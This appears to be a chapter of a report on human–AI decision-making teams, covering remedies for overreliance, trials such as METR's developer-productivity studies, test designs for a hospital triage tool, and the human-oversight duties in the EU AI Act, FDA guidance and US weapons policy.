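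Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, combine training with other remedies in five design principles:

- State the goals and limits of the joint system, including which actions need human review.
- Keep shared records of decisions, sources and changes to the AI.
- Decide which cases deserve attention, when to question an output, and at what confidence level the AI must defer to a person.
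- Divide roles clearly. In lending, for example, the AI could score risks while loan officers settle borderline applications.
- Have operators practice overriding the AI, and review errors with them afterward.

The principles are a sensible checklist, but the paper has no new data and acknowledges that much of the existing evidence comes from laboratories and small deployments. Some of its support is weaker than it appears. For example, it says that clinicians who have learned to question AI outputs can form teams that outperform either the clinician or the AI alone, but the experiment it cites is, judging by its title, about how patients evaluate medical consultations.

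### Matching the remedy to the failure

The remedies address different failures, and none has strong evidence across a range of real workplaces.

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator answers first, or waits | Accepting wrong outputs without thought | Worked against wrong outputs online, without raising overall accuracy; judging first did not help with heart sounds | Time, and possibly more rejection of right outputs |
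| AI and operator analyze separately, then compare | Unstructured use of a chatbot, and echoed opinions | Higher scores with a set procedure in one trial on written cases; full separation untested | Time, and software that keeps the analyses apart |
| Two candidate answers | Fixing on a single output | Helped when the model was right, with no clear benefit when it was wrong | More to read |
| Subtask delegation | Spending effort on parts the AI can handle | No overall gain; promising on a few questions that divide naturally | Losing sight of the actual question |
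| Allocation by case | Poor decisions about when to trust the AI | Worked in some experiments, and in breast screening as a rule for second readings; almost no gain with GPT-5-mini's confidence | Errors among the cases nobody reviews |
| Adaptive ensemble | Ignoring an AI that often disagrees | Simulation only | Endorsing confident mistakes |
| Training on known failures | Not knowing where the AI is weak | People learned simple patterns with immediate feedback | Retraining after updates |

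An organization can use the counts of right and wrong decisions described earlier to choose among these changes. Cognitive forcing would be a poor choice for the radiologists in the knee MRI study, because even if it prevented all 21 of their wrong switches, a 10% rise in their 238 wrong overrides would cancel the benefit. The endoscopists in the colorectal study made more errors by switching than by overriding, so forcing might help them. But most of their switches were correct, and the hospital would need to check that forcing did not prevent too many correct switches.

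## How should an operator and an AI tool be tested together?

An organization deciding whether to adopt an AI tool often has two pieces of evidence: the model's score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) and a survey of people who have used the tool. Even together, these don't test the joint system. The benchmark gives only the AI-alone baseline, so it doesn't show whether operators can tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones. The survey mostly measures how much people trust the tool, not how much they rely on it. Lee (2026) points out in *From Accuracy to Readiness* that people who are short of time may follow even a tool they say they don't trust.

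A survey can also ask people whether the tool makes them faster or more accurate, but their answers can be badly wrong.

### Developers who believed they were faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial run for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The participants were 16 software developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the leading models of early 2025.

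| | Change in completion time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterward | −20% |
| Measured over 246 tasks | +19% (confidence interval +2% to +39%) |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, while the developers believed it had taken about 80. The measured times were also self-reported, but the developers reported them task by task, without having to estimate how long the same task would have taken without AI.

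The result applies to early-2025 tools and to experts working on large projects they knew well. Becker and colleagues found evidence that five features of the setting contributed to the slowdown, and they warn against assuming that AI is unhelpful elsewhere. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier trial at Google, in which 96 engineers worked on the same complex task, and estimates that AI shortened the task by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. The trials used different tools, tasks and developers, so we can't tell which difference explains the opposite results.

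METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI changed completion time by −18% for the ten developers who returned from the original trial (confidence interval −38% to +9%) and by −4% for 47 new ones (−15% to +9%). Neither result is clearly different from zero.

METR (2026) considers these estimates unreliable and thinks the true speedup was probably larger. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common.

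This can distort the result. Suppose a developer's tasks are all equally long, and AI halves the time for half of them and makes no difference to the rest, saving 25% overall. If the developer holds back half of the tasks on which AI helps, only a third of the remaining tasks benefit, and the measured saving falls to 17%.

The argument about missing tasks is sound, but METR's belief that developers had become faster also relies on conversations with participants, and the first trial showed how misleading such impressions can be. In a separate METR survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI (METR, 2026). The median reported gain in the value of their work was lower, at 1.4 to 2 times depending on the question, perhaps because AI leads people to take on quick tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Seven respondents claimed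 at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

A newer design compares two AI models, so no one has to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which each participant was randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and had eight hours to make the same model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8. The pilot had only light review, and its design can't show whether either model is better than no AI.

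### Reader studies

In radiology, the usual way to test a tool is a reader study, in which the same clinicians judge the same cases with and without it. Using the same clinicians avoids mistaking a difference in skill between two groups for an effect of the tool. Researchers normally leave several weeks between readings so that the clinicians forget the cases, and have half the clinicians start with the AI so that practice doesn't favor either condition. The eye-tracking study of breast-screening readers and the experiment in which radiologists read X-rays under four conditions both used versions of this method.

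The precision of a reader study depends on the number of readers R and the number of cases C. In simplified form, the variance of the estimated effect is:

Variance = a/R + b/C + c/(R × C)

Here a is how much the tool's effect varies between readers, b is how much it varies between cases, and c is the remaining variation. Suppose a is 25, b is 400 and c is 2,500, in squared percentage points. With 10 readers and 60 cases, the variance is 2.5 + 6.7 + 4.2 = 13.3, which gives a standard error of 3.7 points. Doubling the readers reduces the standard error to 3.2, and doubling the cases instead reduces it to 2.8. With unlimited readers who all read the same 60 cases, it would still be 2.6.

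Reader studies take place under controlled conditions, which can hide serious problems. The National Academies committee describes an AI for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. In controlled tests it was about as accurate as specialists, but it proved unusable in clinics in Thailand, for reasons that researchers discovered only when they studied it there.

### Randomized trials of assisted work

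A randomized trial can test the tool in ordinary work. Researchers can randomly assign tasks, as METR did; people, as in the Swedish breast-screening trial; or whole workplaces, as in the British trial of AI stethoscopes. In the stethoscope trial, most practices stopped using the device or used it infrequently, which a reader study would have missed.

If a trial assigns individual tasks to be done with or without AI, developers who don't know the assignments in advance may hold back tasks they would hate to do without it, which affects the results. Assigning each developer to use AI for all tasks or none reduces this problem, but more developers may refuse to take part, and the trial needs more of them to detect the same effect.

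Researchers also have to decide which stage of the work to measure. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared 718 companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools increased coding productivity, but the gains didn't fully carry through to software output. With AI agents, code review became a bottleneck. According to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*, developers produced 30% more code, but average review time rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days and there was no statistically significant increase in completed software. A trial that timed only the coding would have overstated the benefit to the company.

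### Joint Activity Testing

Trials and reader studies often report an average effect, which can hide large harm in the cases where the AI is wrong. Researchers at Ohio State University developed Joint Activity Testing to show this harm. They choose cases on which the AI performs well, moderately and badly, and plot people's performance against how right or wrong the AI was on each case. A steep line means that people's performance rises and falls sharply with the AI's.

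They used the method in a nursing study that Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025) calls one of the largest experiments of its kind. About 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. The best ratings were high for patients who needed emergency attention and low for the others. There were four displays:

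- no AI
- a percentage showing how likely the AI thought an emergency was
- the patient's vital signs, with AI annotations marking the relevant data
- both the percentage and the annotations

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference, and annotations alone had a similar but smaller effect than predictions.

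These percentages are relative to how well unaided participants distinguished emergencies from other patients. Suppose they rated emergencies 3 points higher on average. A 60% improvement would widen that gap to 4.8 points. A 100% decline would eliminate it, and a 120% decline would leave participants more worried about the non-emergency patients.

The AI struggled with some cases that unaided participants found easy. Its misleading predictions caused participants to misjudge those cases, so people and the AI did not complement each other as might have been expected.

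An average could easily hide this. Suppose a tool is at its most misleading for 10% of patients and at its most correct for the rest. Using the middle of each range, the average change is 0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 108, or about +43%. A hospital that saw only this figure would think the tool was excellent, even though nurses could no longer recognize an emergency among a tenth of its patients. The average would turn negative only if the tool misled nurses about more than 36% of patients.

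Nearly all the participants were students, and they rated past cases instead of treating patients. There were only ten cases, so the results for the most misleading predictions must come from very few cases. The researchers' argument that lack of effort doesn't explain the harm is weak. They point out that participants did not reliably recognize when predictions were right or wrong, but people who made little effort would also fail to recognize this.

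### A test plan for a triage tool

A hospital might be considering software that labels each patient arriving at its emergency department as urgent or able to wait. A triage nurse sees the label and decides. The software mislabels 2% of patients.

The hospital should test the nurses who will use the software, including new staff and those on the night shift. The nurses should judge some past cases alone and others with the software, and the hospital should score the software's labels without the nurses' input. This provides the three baselines described earlier.

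At a 2% error rate, a random set of 200 cases would contain only about four wrong labels. If a nurse caught two of the four, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of errors she catches would run from about 7% to 93%. More nurses would provide more judgments, but all about the same four errors, and perhaps none of those would be a missed heart attack. Collecting 40 errors at that rate would take about 2,000 cases.

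It's cheaper to oversample the errors. The hospital can run the software on old records with known outcomes, then randomly choose 160 cases that it labeled correctly and 40 that it labeled wrongly. Because 20% of the labels in this set are wrong instead of 2%, the hospital must reweight the results to estimate accuracy with ordinary patients:

Expected accuracy = 0.98 × accuracy when the label is right + 0.02 × accuracy when it is wrong

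The table shows invented results.

| | Label right (160 cases) | Label wrong (40 cases) | Raw score | Reweighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses alone | 90% | 80% | 88% | 89.8% |
| Software alone | 100% | 0% | 80% | 98.0% |
| Nurses with software | 95% | 40% | 84% | 93.9% |

Reweighting the scores shows that the software would make nurses more accurate with ordinary patients, even though the raw scores suggest that it makes them less accurate. Nurses using the software would still be less accurate than the software alone.

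Among 10,000 ordinary patients, nurses with the software would make 490 fewer errors where its label is right and 80 more where it is wrong. If the added errors are more than about six times as harmful as the ones prevented, the software does more harm than good. That could well be the case if the added errors are emergencies sent to the waiting room and the prevented ones are needless urgent labels. The hospital therefore has to report missed emergencies and false alarms separately, and break down both by type of patient, such as children or people with chest pain.

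Reweighting corrects for the mix of cases but not for the extra suspicion that frequent errors may cause. To avoid that suspicion, the hospital could give each of 40 nurses 196 cases with correct labels and four with wrong ones, drawn from the pool of 40 errors. This would produce 160 judgments of wrong labels, but at three minutes a case it would take 400 hours of nurses' time, compared with 40 hours for the same number from the oversampled set. A sensible compromise is to use the oversampled set for most of the testing and have a smaller group work at the normal error rate, to see whether they accept wrong labels more often.

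Nurses should work at the pace of a busy shift, with a queue and interruptions, because a nurse with plenty of time may check labels that she would normally accept. They should also return for several sessions over a few weeks, since a nurse may stop checking after a long run of correct labels, or may learn where the software tends to fail. Comparing sessions without the software at the start and end would show whether her own judgment had changed.

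Lee proposes measures that the hospital could calculate from logs of these sessions. "Accept-on-wrong" counts cases of overreliance, and "changed-to-wrong" counts cases in which the operator had the right answer before seeing the output and then switched to a wrong one. The hospital can measure changed-to-wrong only if nurses record a judgment before seeing the output. This alters the procedure, so the hospital should do it in only some sessions unless it plans to have nurses judge first in practice. Lee does not specify what scores would show that a team is ready.

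### Monitoring after release

Even a good test can go out of date, because the relationship between the data an AI receives and the right answer can change over time. Engineers call this concept drift. In the triage example, it might happen if a new virus changed the early signs of serious illness. The National Academies committee calls for regular audits of AI systems, a record of unexpected behavior that users and supervisors can add to, and requests for user feedback after software updates.

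The hospital can detect a problem sooner if it learns more patients' outcomes. Suppose it sees 100 patients a day and the software's error rate doubles from 2% to 4%. If staff learn every patient's outcome, the number of known errors rises from about 14 a week to 28, far more than chance would normally produce. If they learn only a tenth of the outcomes, they need about ten weeks to gather the same evidence.

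The hospital is least likely to learn what happened to patients the software labeled as able to wait, since some go home and seek help elsewhere. It should follow up a random sample of these patients instead of relying on complaints. It should also monitor how often nurses override the software. If overrides become rarer while the software's error rate stays the same, nurses may be checking its labels less.

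### The case for evaluating AI with people

*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI researchers should also test models working with people, instead of leaving this to the organizations that use the models. Most benchmarks compare an AI working alone with a person working alone, and researchers often consider a problem solved once the AI wins. The paper argues that benchmarks influence what developers build, so this practice encourages systems that replace people, which could lower wages and increase inequality. It also gives developers little reason to improve abilities that matter mainly when a model works with someone, such as asking clarifying questions, expressing uncertainty and helping the user learn.

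Testing with people may not have the social effect its advocates hope for. In many of the experiments described earlier, the AI alone outscored the joint system, and publishing both scores could strengthen the case for replacing the operator. Whatever the social effect, a company that expects people to use its model needs to know how well they perform with it.

Kulveit and colleagues want to keep tests of the AI alone for basic screening. Developers would then use simulated users to compare designs quickly, and test with real people when a system nears release. As a first benchmark, they suggest real software problems under four conditions: a person alone, an AI alone, the two working at the same time, and the two taking turns. The AI-alone condition would help show whether people improve on the AI's work, which METR's developer trials did not measure because they tested only whether AI helped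 the developers.

One objection to joint testing is its cost. In METR's 2025 trial, developers spent about 490 hours on the tasks, so at $150 an hour their pay alone cost about $74,000. That is a small sum for a company that plans to give a tool to thousands of employees, but a lot to spend on testing every version of a model. METR says such trials may become more expensive as AI improves, because doing the tasks without it will take comparatively more effort. Joint Activity Testing is also slower and more expensive than automated tests, as its creators acknowledge.

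Kulveit and colleagues reply that researchers could share platforms and recruit participants through crowdsourcing, and that only some systems need the most expensive tests. Simulated users would provide faster results, though Kulveit and colleagues accept that these probably underrepresent fatigue, biases and the variety of real people. In the Oxford chatbot study, simulated patients' scores were unrelated to real users' scores across the scenarios, so a developer who relied on such a simulation might fix the wrong problems.

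Models that change before a study ends are harder to deal with. The reporting guidelines for clinical trials of AI, SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI, emphasize recording the model's version, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Prescribing in Opioid Use Disorder Care*. Readers then know which model the results apply to, but not whether the results still hold for a later version.

A team can reuse much of a study after an update. The hospital in the triage example could keep its cases and the nurses' unaided scores, run the new version on the same 200 cases, and see which labels had changed. If 12 had, testing 40 nurses on those cases at three minutes per case would take 24 hours, compared with 400 hours for the full set. This works only if the nurses respond to the unchanged labels as before. They may not if the update has changed how much they trust the software, so the hospital should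 also have a few nurses repeat the full test.

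## When is human oversight effective, and what do the rules require?

Human oversight is a person's task of noticing that an AI system is failing and preventing the harm. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

- Causal power: she can change what the system does or what results from it.
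- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk.
- Self-control: she can choose an action and carry it out, which requires her to stay attentive.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk.

The definition leaves out competence because a competent person is just more likely to meet the other conditions. It treats time pressure as something that can undermine those conditions. An organization checking its own arrangements may find it easier to look for five things: power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, the ability to judge them, enough time, and a reason to intervene. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) also separates having the right information from interpreting it correctly.

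### A benefits officer who approves refusals

In this example, a public agency's software proposes refusals of housing benefit, and an officer must approve each one before it takes effect. The software proposes to refuse one applicant because her income last month was over the limit. Her payslip shows that part of the money was back pay, which officers must ignore under the benefit rules. An officer who meets all five conditions opens the payslip, recognizes the back pay and rejects the proposed refusal. The table shows the same case with one condition removed at a time.

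| What is missing | What the agency has done | Why the wrong refusal goes through |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Made the "reject" button send the case back to the software | The software issues the same refusal again |
| Facts | Left the payslip off the officer's screen | She sees only "income over limit" |
| Ability to judge | Given the job to someone who never learned the rule on back pay | She sees the payslip and thinks the software is right |
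| Time | Set a target of 300 cases in a seven-hour day | She has 84 seconds per case, and reading the file takes four minutes |
| A reason to intervene | Required a written report for every reversal and counted reversals against her | She suspects an error and approves the refusal anyway |

The agency's records would look the same in all five rows, since an officer approved the refusal in each. But the remedies differ. For example, a training course would help in the third row but not in the first.

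At four minutes per file, the officer can read 105 of the day's 300 files. Suppose 30 of the 300 refusals are wrong. If she picks files at random, she can expect to find at most about 10 of the errors. Sterz and colleagues suggest that software could select the outputs most in need of review. If the 105 files it selected included 24 of the 30 errors, she could find up to 24, but nobody would review the other six.

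An overseer's reasons to intervene depend on details of the procedure. Sterz and colleagues point out that having to justify decisions can make overseers more careful, but that if only overrides require a report, overseers may avoid overriding even when they should. The agency could remove that incentive by also asking for reasons on a random sample of approvals. An overseer can also have conflicting duties, for instance if she has a target for reducing benefit payments. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that employers can't guarantee that overseers have good intentions, but can make it more likely by designing a satisfying job.

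Sterz and colleagues derived the four conditions from conceptual analysis, not from an experiment, and deliberately left terms like "sufficient" unspecified. It can be hard to tell whether an overseer has sufficient knowledge until she misses something. For example, the physicians working with a failing heart-sound classifier could overrule it at any time, but few noticed its decline.

Gaube and colleagues instead judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They distinguish three levels of ambition: taking over when the AI fails, detecting its errors, and achieving complementarity. The benefits officer can be useful just by detecting errors. An agency probably needs both approaches, because it can check the conditions to find what to fix and measure the results to see whether the fix worked.

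### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act sets special duties for high-risk systems. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, these include systems used in employment, education, migration and access to essential services. The benefits software would therefore probably count. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops the system, from the deployer, which uses it.

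Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context.

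The fourth paragraph lists five things that the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| Article 14(4) | What the benefits officer would need |
|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | To know that the software handles irregular pay badly, and to see a sudden rise in refusals |
| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | To know that she may start approving refusals without looking for evidence |
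| (c) Interpret the output correctly | To know that "income over limit" refers to one month |
| (d) Decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it | A "reject" button that actually stops the refusal |
| (e) Intervene or stop the system safely | A way to halt refusals without also halting benefit payments |

The word "enable" limits how much this list requires. The list concerns what overseers can do, but it sets no minimum share of errors they must catch and does not require anyone to test them. It also does not mention time or a reason to intervene. Sterz and colleagues note that point (c) covers the system's output but nothing in the list covers its input. In the benefits case, the mistake was in the input, because the software treated back pay as ordinary income.

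Point (b), unusually for a law, names a psychological tendency, that of relying automatically or too much on a system's outputs, especially when the system gives recommendations for a person to decide on. But providers need only enable overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency. Awareness may not be enough, since a language model's errors misled even physicians trained in AI literacy. Sterz and colleagues find the point out of place because exhaustion, motivation and several other biases also affect oversight.

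The law can also be read more strictly. The first paragraph requires that people can oversee the system effectively, and Sterz and colleagues treat this as a minimum standard that the measures as a whole must meet. On that reading, a provider that only warned officers about automation bias would not comply if the officers still missed most errors. Courts will have to decide how effective oversight must be.

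The deployer has its own duties under Article 26. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. Support could include enough time, but the article doesn't mention time and lets deployers organize their own resources. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. These duties matter because the agency, not the provider, set the target of 300 cases a day.

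*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) contrasts Article 14 with Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". That phrase is naturally read as requiring a person to take part in the decision. An officer who signs every refusal after 84 seconds might satisfy a literal reading of Article 22, but that wouldn't make her oversight effective. A colleague who approves no individual refusals but monitors the software closely and can stop it may provide better oversight.

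For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, Article 14 generally requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive this for police, migration, border and asylum work. Separate checks are important because assigning two people can leave neither clearly responsible for catching a problem, a risk Gaube and colleagues found when they applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers.

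The requirements fit AI agents less well. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that Article 14(4) assumes overseers can follow the system's behavior in real time and halt or reverse it, which is hard with agents, whose users already tire of approving their actions.

### When the duties apply

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The EU postponed them in July 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Articles 14 and 26 now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed fields, such as the benefits software. They apply from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

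Systems in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterward, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even without such a change. If the agency installed its software in 2026 and never changed it significantly, the duties might not apply to it for almost four years.

The postponement left the wording of Article 14 unchanged but softened a separate duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy, and now they have to take measures to support its development. In its draft guidelines on classifying high-risk AI (2026), the European Commission promises further guidelines on how to comply with the high-risk requirements, though such guidelines don't bind the courts.

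### Medical software and weapons

In the United States, a clinician's ability to check a recommendation can decide whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software. In 2016, Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is FDA's current guidance on that exclusion. To be excluded, software must meet four criteria. One, quoted in the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), is that health professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so they don't have to rely primarily on it. Software that analyzes medical images doesn't qualify, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), so an AI that reads X-rays still counts as a medical device.

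The law firm Arthur Cox explains in *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems* that in the EU, by contrast, a system can be high-risk even if a person is involved, under the Commission's draft guidelines. Human oversight is one of the duties that apply to high-risk systems. The American criterion has less support in the evidence, because it depends on whether the software is meant to allow an independent review, and people in many of the experiments described earlier could have checked an output but didn't.

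Lawyers writing on JD Supra describe the FDA's January 2026 revision differently. *“Deregulation” on the Menu* reports that the agency removed a discussion of automation bias and time-critical decisions, which had affected whether software counted as merely supporting a professional. *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* reports that the agency still warns about automation bias and still regulates software for time-critical decisions as a device. Both accounts can be true if the FDA dropped these factors from one criterion but kept them as reasons for requiring independent review.

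For software that does count as a device, the FDA has endorsed testing the person and the AI together. In 2021, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published ten principles for machine learning in medical devices. One is that where a person is involved, developers should focus on the performance of the human-AI team, not just the model. This principle fits the evidence better than a rule about what a clinician could review, but the principles are not binding.

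The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". US officials say that no single level is right for every situation and that judgment doesn't require manual control of the weapon. A commander can exercise judgment by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to use the weapon, without approving each shot. The directive also requires realistic testing, training, and controls that trained operators can readily understand. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

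This policy relies less on someone catching an error at the last moment than the benefits procedure does. In the agency, the equivalent would be for senior managers to test the software and decide which applications it may refuse. But "appropriate" is as open to interpretation as "effectively" in Article 14. A commander who chooses the setting well may also still be unable to stop a particular mistake. Gaube and colleagues note that some scholars question whether human oversight of lethal autonomous weapons is ethically defensible.

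### Does requiring oversight make bad systems acceptable?

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. He examined 41 policy documents from around the world. His argument, which Sterz and colleagues summarize, has three main steps:

1. Governments respond to worries about flawed algorithms by requiring a person to oversee them.
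2. The evidence suggests that people can't reliably do this. They miss errors, and they also override correct outputs.
3. The requirement therefore offers false reassurance, and allows agencies to use systems that the public might otherwise reject.

Suppose the officer in the benefits case catches three of the 30 wrong refusals each day. The agency can truthfully tell critics that an officer approves every refusal, but 27 people a day are still wrongly refused. If the agency could not have defended the software without the officer, her approval has made a flawed system acceptable without making it much safer.

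Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre have provided some of the most direct evidence for Green's second step. In their experiment, 1,400 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI. Participants were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one programmed to be fair, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Their choices showed less gender bias with the fair AI but still reflected their own biases. In interviews afterward, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

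The experiment shows that experienced professionals can fail as overseers, but at least two of the five conditions may have been missing. Discrimination is hard to recognize in a single recommendation because it usually shows only when someone compares many applicants. The interviews also suggest that some participants had little reason to intervene. The result therefore doesn't show that overseers would fail if these conditions were met.

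Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, argues that deadlines and productivity targets can turn human review in US public agencies into a formality. He reports that people came to rely more over time on systems that gave direct answers, and that this reliance made them worse at spotting even obvious errors later. The article is an opinion piece without figures, so it is weaker evidence than the Commission's experiment.

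### Who takes the blame?

Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone, which partly fitted the Tempe crash, is about who gets blamed after a failure. She developed it from accidents such as the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. In her account, people blamed the operators closest to the accident, who had limited control over the automated system, and this protected the system and its makers.

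The conditions of effective oversight help show when such blame is unfair. Sterz and colleagues hold that a person is morally responsible for something if she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control with respect to it. An officer with a useless "reject" button lacks causal power. One who has no payslip, doesn't know the rule or has only 84 seconds lacks the knowledge she needs. In those four cases, blaming her for the refusal would make her a moral crumple zone, unless her lack of knowledge was her own fault. In the fifth case, where she suspects an error but approves the refusal to protect her own record, she bears some responsibility, as do the managers who penalized reversals.

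Overseers seem to notice when they have no real influence. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants oversaw a system and a drone crashed. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. This doesn't show whether an employer or a court would judge them the same way. The accidents Elish discusses show that blame can be misplaced, but a few well-known cases aren't enough to establish how often this happens.

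### What a person can still contribute

One reply to Green is that average accuracy is the wrong measure of an overseer's value. Suppose that among 300 proposed refusals, the officer reverses five wrong ones and five correct ones. The number of errors stays at 30. But a wrong refusal could make a family lose its home, whereas a wrong approval costs the agency money that it may be able to recover. The officer has done some good even though the software alone would have been just as accurate.

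A human reviewer can also learn things that the software can't, for example when an applicant explains that she missed a deadline because she was in the hospital. Sterz and colleagues report hopes that people will judge unusual cases better and take more account of ethics and social norms. An applicant may also want someone who can explain the decision and answer for it.

A 2020 study of real work at a US child-abuse hotline, by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, gives this reply some support. Hotline staff used an algorithm's risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. The software sometimes displayed incorrect scores, and staff were less likely to follow the recommendation in those cases, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They also had information beyond the score, which the professionals in the Commission's experiment may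 have lacked. The study shows that overseers can resist some errors in practice, but it doesn't show that they catch enough of them to justify using a poor system.

The need for explanation and appeal is also a weaker reason than it seems for having officers approve every refusal. An applicant may benefit more from an appeal to someone who has 40 minutes and the full file than from an officer's approval after 84 seconds. But many people with a good case never appeal, so the agency can't rely on appeals alone to find its errors.

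### Watching for patterns

Another reply is that organizations can detect failures that no single operator could see. Gaube and colleagues describe three layers of oversight. In real-time oversight, someone corrects individual outputs. In systemic oversight, developers or managers study many outputs together and retrain the system or change the work process around it. In compliance oversight, someone enforces legal and contractual duties. People in different layers have to communicate, so that an officer who keeps seeing the same error can report it to someone who can fix the software.

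Suppose the benefits software wrongly refuses 12% of applicants with weekly pay and 4% of everyone else. An officer who handles ten weekly-paid applicants would see about one wrong refusal (10 × 0.12 = 1.2), even if she recognized every error. At the 4% rate she would expect 0.4, so she could easily put the difference down to chance. Across fifty such officers, the agency would have about 60 wrong refusals among 500 weekly-paid applicants, compared with 20 at the 4% rate, and that difference is far too large to be chance.

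The agency can find this pattern only if it knows which refusals were wrong. It can't learn that from officers' approvals if the officers are missing errors, so a separate team would have to recheck a random sample of files with enough time and the original documents. Article 26 requires the agency to suspend the system when it has "reason" to suspect a risk, but without such checks it might never have one.

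Green himself prefers institutional oversight, but he wants it to begin before an agency adopts an algorithm. The agency would have to justify using the algorithm and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review and approve the plan. This answers his own objection better than monitoring alone, which starts only after the software has begun to affect people.

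Direct evidence that institutional oversight reduces harm is still scarce. Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, and it helped them identify unclear responsibilities and other risks. They did not measure whether it reduced harm. An institution can also neglect oversight, as Uber did when supervisors rarely reviewed the videos of its test drivers. The benefits agency could at least test its officers before it starts using the software, as the hospital would test its triage nurses.
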